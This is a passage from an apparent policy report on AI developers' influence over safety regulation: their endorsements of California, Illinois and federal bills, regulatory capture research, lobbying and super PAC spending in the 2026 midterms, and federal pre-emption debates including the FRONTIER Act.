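Yandle illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Regulators are also content, because a simple ban is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the "solution" to a real public concern also moved money from one group to another. In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the theory "perhaps novel but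 crude", though scholars had by then applied it to subjects as varied as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" model of regulation to AI. Safety advocates, most of them sincere, are the Baptists, and the established developers are the bootleggers. The institute argues that these developers have good reason to want protection from competition, because quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and about ten companies are close behind the five or six that take turns in the lead.

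This shows that developers have a motive, but the analogy is imperfect. Bootleggers profit from a Sunday closing law because they ignore it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to obey the laws they endorse. The frontier laws also spare most of the companies that a self-interested developer would want to burden, since small developers fall below the compute threshold or face no fines. The model also doesn't show that a law is bad, since a Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers lobbied for it.

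### Anthropic and SB 53

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, KQED reported in September 2025. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that it preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. It also warned that without legal requirements, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

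The law added little to what Anthropic already did. The company had maintained a public safety policy since 2023 and released test results with its models. Two months before endorsing the bill, it had published an outline for a transparency law with much the same duties. McKay noted in *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* that many frontier laboratories already did what the bill would require. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, nearly two weeks before the law took effect. The main additions were deadlines for reporting incidents to the state, confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and the possibility of a fine.

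A company that wanted only to preserve its existing practice could have supported this law. But Anthropic also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules, and both changes would have made the law more demanding. The law's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue is evidence against a plan to crush start-ups.

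Fear of being undercut fits the evidence best. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026, it made any future pause depend on having a significant lead over competitors, the same reasoning as in the invented example above. The change also shows that SB 53 does little about this problem, because the law requires Anthropic's rivals to publish a safety policy but not to adopt a good one.

Amendments made shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill weakened it. One of them narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This is probably why a developer need not report a loss of control that injures nobody, such as the attack on Hugging Face ten months later. Nothing shows that Anthropic asked for this change, but it endorsed the bill that contained it.

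### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's record is harder to explain by concern about risk alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that regulation was essential, but in August 2024 the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, presents this lobbying as proof that the industry's enthusiasm for rules was never serious. OpenAI said it objected because the bill would slow progress and because Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI.

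In April 2026 OpenAI supported a separate Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's Niedermeyer warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land's account of WIRED's reporting. She added that state laws can work if they move towards a common system with federal rules.

OpenAI then endorsed SB 315. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's blanket support for the earlier bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. This is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI spokesperson's April statement, which praised "approaches like this" for focusing on serious harm. OpenAI may have changed its mind after public criticism, or one part of the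 company may not have checked what another was endorsing.

A wish for uniform rules explains the endorsement of SB 315 fairly well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as the third to use the same core template, after California's and New York's. Mondaq quotes OpenAI saying the three states were starting to create "a de facto national framework". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, a voluntary document designed to match all three laws. The company had therefore prepared for most of SB 315 before the governor signed it.

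The yearly outside audit is the exception, because a desire for uniformity alone does not explain why OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI could have asked Illinois to copy California exactly, but it accepted a duty that it cannot drop and that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. The concession was still fairly small. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the audit relatively modest, because it only holds a developer to its own framework. Anthropic, which claims to have supported SB 315 before any other laboratory, had already promised a similar check in its 2024 safety policy, a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

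SB 315's exemptions are the same as California's, so small developers do not have to undergo the audit. Large companies that had done less voluntary safety work are the most likely to regret SB 315.

### Two Californian bills on auditors

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both backed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on verification organisations and AI auditors that Governor Newsom signed. These endorsements are much weaker evidence of the companies' motives than support for a bill that binds developers would be. Both bills place duties on auditors, and no developer has to hire one until another law makes audits compulsory.

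The early 2025 version of SB 813 was more controversial. The AI Now Institute called it troubling because companies could have used a safety certificate as a shield against lawsuits. Private bodies approved by the attorney general would have issued the certificates, though developers could have chosen which body to use. The institute therefore overstated the point when it described the system as self-certification.

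Even without a formal shield, a certificate can help a developer in court. A company sued for negligence must usually show that it took reasonable care, and a state-approved verifier's opinion may impress a jury. Support for SB 813 could therefore reflect concern about risk, a wish for legal protection, or both. If both companies now support the proposal to make audits compulsory in California, that will be stronger evidence of concern about risk.

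### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has gone further in a bill it wrote itself. In autumn 2026, the company shared a private draft, based on a framework it had published in June, with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic already does most of this, and California already requires much of it.

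Two parts would be new. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, which is broader than the Illinois audit. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the listed kinds. The government could also block a model, but only under narrow conditions:

- The model must create a foreseeable danger in the near future, on a scale of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion.
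- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- Only the Department of Commerce may act, and it must first persuade a federal judge in Washington.

California's officials have proposed a stronger shutdown power than the one in Anthropic's draft. Their order would take effect before any court ruled on it, while Anthropic's draft would let the model keep running until a judge acted. Judges can grant emergency orders quickly, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on the scale Anthropic's draft requires. The power in that draft could still be used, because the test concerns future harm and an earlier attack could serve as evidence of it.

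The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The spending test would close a gap in the state laws, under which a laboratory with billions from investors but few customers faces no fine. A company with a billion-dollar research budget can afford an evaluator, and smaller companies would be exempt, so the framework is weak evidence that established developers support regulation to hold back new rivals.

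The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Any judgement of Anthropic's motives depends partly on this exchange. The company is offering to let a court stop its models, which goes beyond current law and which a firm interested only in its reputation would not need to do. But the power it has drafted is weaker than the one California may pass in 2027, though the company may sincerely think a judge should decide.

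### How companies influence the rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a developer talks a legislator out of a badly drafted rule, or when officials write a bad law without industry influence.

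Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They invited nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They asked the experts what they thought companies wanted, showed them a table of ways to influence policy, and asked which of these mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

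The experts described four channels of influence that apply directly to the cases above. **Agenda-setting**, mentioned in 15 interviews, means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct **advocacy**, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Nine experts pointed to the **management of information**, for example when OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Companies also gain influence by **hiring** former officials, who bring contacts. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

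Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they mostly feared it would lead to weak rules or none, whereas the public debate was usually about rules that would keep out competitors. Only three discussed competition, and one said barriers to entry were irrelevant for "billion-dollar training runs". Another suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would require little change from them and force competitors to catch up. SB 53, which passed a year and a half later, fits this description well. An expert said voluntary documents such as Anthropic's safety policy "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation".

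Interviews with seventeen experts can't establish how common any of these practices are, and showing the experts a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before any frontier safety law had passed. They are mainly useful for identifying which practices to look for.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, August 2025) focuses more on rules that enrich companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites its explanation that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. According to its abstract, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, Metcalf's paper aims to urge caution, describe the injustices that captured safety rules could cause, and criticise proposed remedies. Metcalf shows that capture is a serious possibility, but not that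 it has happened. For the state laws, his worry also seems less pressing than the interviewees' worry about weak rules, since those laws exempt small companies and require little of large ones.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, treating governments as complicit in the industry's interference. If this view is right, an official's approval of a law is no better evidence that the law serves the public than a company's approval.

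### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union gave developers a formal role in detailing their own duties. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are short, so the Commission's AI Office organised a Code of Practice to explain how companies could comply. Industry was already well represented in Brussels. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the AI company Mistral, had lobbied for a provision in the act that would have exempted Mistral.

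Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Code in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave large companies privileged access.

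The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that companies need only consider, which drew protests from several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act. The final Code, published in July 2025, names four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It requires developers to publish summaries of their safety documents only where necessary to deal with a risk, which is weaker than California's rule.

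The final Code didn't give developers everything they might have wanted. It still requires outside evaluation, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Code demands extensive measures against misuse, a subject that gets little attention in the act. They also warn that the discretion left to companies and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the rules.

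About two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The act still binds companies that refuse, and they must show in some other way that they comply. This arrangement protects the public better than a purely voluntary agreement, because a signatory that abandons the Code still faces the same legal duties and fines.

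### What developer support gains and costs

Developer support seems to help laws pass. Most of the industry opposed SB 1047, which was vetoed, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. An endorsement makes it harder for other companies to claim that compliance is impossible. It can also reassure a governor who worries about driving an industry out of the state.

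Companies and legislators may both support a bill because it is mild, so a bill that companies endorsed might have passed without their help. California's governor vetoed the amended SB 1047 despite Anthropic's cautious approval.

There is also a good case that developer support limits a law's strength. Sponsors who want a company's endorsement have to offer a text the company can accept, and once they have the endorsement, they are reluctant to risk losing it. The resulting law then becomes a template. Illinois and New York largely adopted a system that began with documents the laboratories had written voluntarily, and none of the three laws lets officials stop a dangerous model.

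This limit can move. California's legislators found audits too demanding in 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted them in Illinois the next year. A company compares a bill with what it expects if the bill fails. If it expects no law, it will support only a very weak one, but if it expects a strict law, it may endorse a moderate one. Advocates who want companies to endorse a stronger bill therefore need outside leverage, such as public anger, a lawsuit or another state's tougher proposal.

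### The case for private governance

Some critics argue that governments should not regulate frontier AI through a central agency because of the danger of regulatory capture. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such an agency would adapt too slowly and would be a poor choice both politically and practically. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted SB 813.

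Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies that set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for injury or damage) over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because models now change almost weekly and a threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date.

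The plan's advantages are that several bodies could try different methods while nobody knows which works best, and that a company could not control the whole system by influencing one agency. The R Street Institute would rely on the market even more. It expects developers and users to abandon a private body whose assurances prove worthless, and cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as private firms that already provide such services.

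Competition between private AI regulators could reward the most lenient one, as happened with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The agencies lost credibility only after the damage was done. Ball anticipates such a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but they depend on the government overseeing the private regulators, and companies could try to capture that oversight too.

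Ball's plan would also change who can put pressure on developers, because certification would block some of the lawsuits that injured users' families can now bring. In return, the public would get standards that a developer follows only while it chooses to remain certified. Developers would stay certified mainly because they fear lawsuits, and that fear is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

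## Lobbying, campaign money and the pre-emption of state law

In 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois' SB 315. The same year, its president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a group that spent $8 million to defeat the legislator behind New York's frontier AI law. Besides endorsing bills, developers and their executives influence safety rules by paying lobbyists, funding election campaigns and trying to move decisions from the states to Congress, where opponents can stop a bill more easily.

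### How money acts on a bill

A company with well-connected lobbyists gets meetings with legislators that most citizens would not. It can use those meetings to supply information the legislators lack, such as how many engineers it would need to meet a 72-hour reporting deadline. The information may be accurate, but a legislator with a few overworked aides will hear much less from the people who would benefit from the deadline.

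Campaign money also works as a threat. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to Fairshake, a political committee funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raised a large fund for the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted, and gave generously to friendly candidates in both parties. Threatening candidates costs much less than campaigning against them. A fund of $100 million could pay for about 12 campaigns of $8 million each, but all 535 members of Congress have to consider whether they might be targets.

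Money is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one, because a bill has to pass many separate decisions. Suppose a safety bill faces seven of them, in committees, on the floor of each chamber and on the president's desk, with an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8^7, or about 21%. An opponent who wins over one committee chair and cuts the chance at that stage to 40% halves the overall chance to about 10%. A supporter who makes the same stage certain raises the overall chance only to 26%.

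### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a company record for federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. The 2026 figures below come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which relays The Verge. The older figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

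| Organisation | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | July–September 2026 | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| AARP (older Americans) | July–September 2023 | $3.9 million |
| Recording Industry Association of America | July–September 2023 | $1.5 million |
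| Anthropic | July–September 2023 | At least $50,000 |

The three AI companies' lobbying filings for 2026 add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. That difference makes the filings hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain the extra $1.7 million. The lower figure is safer to use because anyone can check it against the filings.

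American unions together spend at least this much. They have reported roughly $50 million a year in federal lobbying, or about $12 million a quarter, according to the research group OpenSecrets. But that money covers pensions, trade, health care and much else, and very little of it goes to rules on how developers test models. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's declared lobbying spending in the European Union at €151 million a year, up by a third in two years. That total also covers much more than AI safety, since it includes companies that make no AI models.

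Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject in a lobbying filing doesn't establish whether a company supported or opposed it, and that spending doesn't prove success. Anthropic's third-quarter list ranged from children's online safety to export controls on chips. OpenAI's included oversight of AI safety and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

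Anthropic, which wants some rules, spent more than OpenAI, and in that year's elections the AI campaign network that favoured regulation spent more than its rival. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation at all.

### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future and Public First both work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Each group has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single, light set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,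 2026).

Public First followed some months later and wants stricter rules. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the company's money went to elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
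| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The two totals add up to at least $117 million, while Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Stan cites, counted $79 million from AI super PACs. The tracker covers only House and Senate seats, so it leaves out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Public First's own figure may also include costs that federal election records don't tie to any candidate.

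Even $117 million is less than some others have spent on politics. NDTV Profit puts Fairshake's spending at $166 million and Elon Musk's at more than $445 million.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district in Manhattan, where the party's June primary effectively decided the seat. He finished second, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

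The two networks' figures for spending on Bores, $8.1 million for Leading the Future and about $15 million for Public First, add up to about $23.1 million, but Sledge found a total of $21.3 million in Federal Election Commission records. Leading the Future's figure is fairly exact, so most of the $1.8 million gap is probably in Public First's round number, which may include polling or other costs outside those records. On either count, the race took a large share of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all congressional primaries (42% using Sledge's total).

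Leading the Future can claim that it punished Bores for writing a state AI law, as the Fairshake method requires. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not elect an opponent of regulation. Bores lost despite Public First's spending. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent anything, so it is unclear whether the $8 million spent against him caused his defeat.

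The victory also had drawbacks. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman withheld his second $25 million after complaints from OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group in October and said he wouldn't give again, according to NDTV Profit.

### Why 41 out of 48 does not measure influence

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59%. These rates reflect the networks' choice of races more than the effect of their money. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and many of its candidates had little record on AI. Sledge found that, up to late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

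A group's influence is the number of seats its candidates won minus the number they would have won without it. Suppose that, without Leading the Future's help, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97.5% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 25% chance. The expected number of winners without its help would be 40 × 0.975 + 8 × 0.25 = 41. Since 41 actually won, the money would have gained no extra seats.

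Now suppose that each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 45% chance of winning without help. About eight would have won, so ten winners would suggest that the group added two. The standard deviation is also about two seats, so luck could easily explain the difference. The group with the lower success rate may have had more influence, but the win counts are not enough to show whether it did.

Leading the Future's largest attempt to win a competitive race in November failed. It spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state that usually votes heavily Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

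Donors may give to candidates who are likely to win anyway in order to gain their goodwill, but that goodwill is unreliable. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for "federal guardrails".

The deterrent effect is harder to judge, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear rarely says so. The public evidence suggests it was weak. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 a few weeks after Bores lost, and California's officials proposed a shutdown power in November. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members would fear voters on this issue more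 than pro-AI spending.

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. It can also achieve a lot without winning seats if its aim is to keep Congress from acting.

### Pre-emption as a choice of arena

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. This is called pre-emption, and Congress can decide how far it goes. For example, federal law lets states set a minimum wage above the federal one but bars them from regulating air fares at all.

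If a developer has failed to stop safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a single federal law limiting what states can require could override all three. Later bills would also be easier for the developer to block in Congress. A California safety bill needs a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, while most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one.

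But the companies also have to get pre-emption of state laws through Congress, where they face the same obstacles. Since 2025, supporters of pre-emption have therefore looked for ways around them.

Their first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. According to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), the Senate version would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI regulations. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, on an amendment from Republican Marsha Blackburn. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

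Many of the senators in the 99 to 1 majority objected to a moratorium with no federal rules to replace the state ones, so the vote did not show that all 99 opposed pre-emption. Blackburn herself later proposed a national law that would displace state AI laws while adding protections for children and artists (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

### Executive Order 14365

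President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states that have them. In the same order, Trump called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard".

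An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law by itself, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days. In July 2026, EPIC raised a similar objection to a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as partly displaced by federal rules. EPIC said the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

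Butler is right that a state law stays in force until Congress pre-empts it or a court strikes it down. But a state may back down before either happens to avoid the expense of a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. It was unusual because it bound developers, though it covered discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

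The lawsuits probably helped weaken Colorado's law, but it was already under pressure. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, local businesses had lobbied against it, and legislators had postponed it once.

Pressure from Washington was clearer in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill to require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without a dissenting vote, but the Senate did not pass it.

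Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, large frontier developers would have faced federal duties, including audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

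Many of the groups that want regulation criticised the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen among the critics of its pre-emption clause, and two software and technology trade associations among the clause's supporters. More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

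Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, told Roll Call that the bipartisan AI draft would turn the existing floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The sponsors also had to deal with Congress's committees. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight of them, so they divided it into 11 parts, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. (Crowell & Moring date it to June, but that is the date of the draft. Obernolte introduced the bill itself on 23 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, so its emergency powers are not evidence of what Congress wanted before the attack.)

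The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each adds duties to the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
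| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The July bill would be stronger in several ways than any current state law. A loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas Illinois' auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

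The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge first. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could face ten years in prison.

The bill also has weaknesses as a safety law. The official who runs the system could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if smaller models turned out to be dangerous. The emergency power would belong to one cabinet secretary, who might not want to use it. In exchange for these federal duties, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

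A state could argue that its existing law is not "new", but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could choose to sue to enforce the federal duties. States would also keep their general consumer law, their rules for deployers and their laws on protecting children.

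After the election Trahan changed the bill's federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive, according to a summary she released on 19 November. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

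### One state audit under each version

The table compares how each federal measure would affect Illinois' requirement for a yearly outside audit and a stricter California proposal, under which the state would license auditors and assign them to developers.

| Federal measure | Illinois' yearly audit | California's assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium proposed in 2025 | Illinois could not enforce it for ten years, or would lose federal money if it did; no federal audit replaces it | The same |
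| Executive Order 14365 | It stays in force unless a court strikes it down | California may adopt them but risks a lawsuit and some broadband money |
| Draft of June 2026 | A federal audit every six months replaces it for three years | California could not adopt them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A federal yearly audit probably replaces it | California could not adopt them, with no end date |
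| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | It survives if it protects more than the federal audit does | They would probably survive |

Under the July bill, Illinois residents would lose little immediately. The federal audit closely resembles the one in SB 315 and would also cover some developers that spend heavily but earn too little to fall under Illinois' law. Residents would lose out later, when experience showed that audits needed to be stricter and no state could act. SB 315 became possible because Illinois could go further than California had.

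The July bill's ceiling also has no expiry date. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia criticised a "three-year" pre-emption provision in December. However, that limit was in the June draft.

A federal floor is hard to apply when it isn't clear which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires an audit every six months that checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, while federal law requires a yearly audit that also examines whether the framework is adequate. If Congress doesn't say how to compare them, developers and states will argue about it in court.

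### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that AI models and their dangers cross state lines. A model that California considers safe enough can harm people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Companies add that many different state laws raise costs without making anyone safer.

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a debate on 1 December, he gave the example of online safety, where some laws require a service to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information it could use to do so. He also said that small companies find it hardest to comply with many sets of rules and may withdraw from some states.

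CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put a figure on this argument in November 2025, when he estimated that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much productivity would rise if adoption were faster. The total would fall to about $320 billion if the extra revenue were half as large, and to about $39 billion if state laws didn't slow adoption at all.

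The estimate is also weak evidence about the effects of frontier safety laws. Wagener's analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, on many subjects, of which 131 became law. Three state laws that make a few very large companies publish frameworks and report accidents are unlikely to stop an insurance firm or a factory from adopting AI. The FRONTIER Act would leave most other state AI laws in place, so even its original ceiling would not produce most of the claimed savings. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, which leaves out most of the harm that state laws might prevent.

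The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws in general, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and core duties. The companies may reasonably fear that this similarity won't last. A federal minimum standard would do little to reassure them, since each state could still add different requirements.

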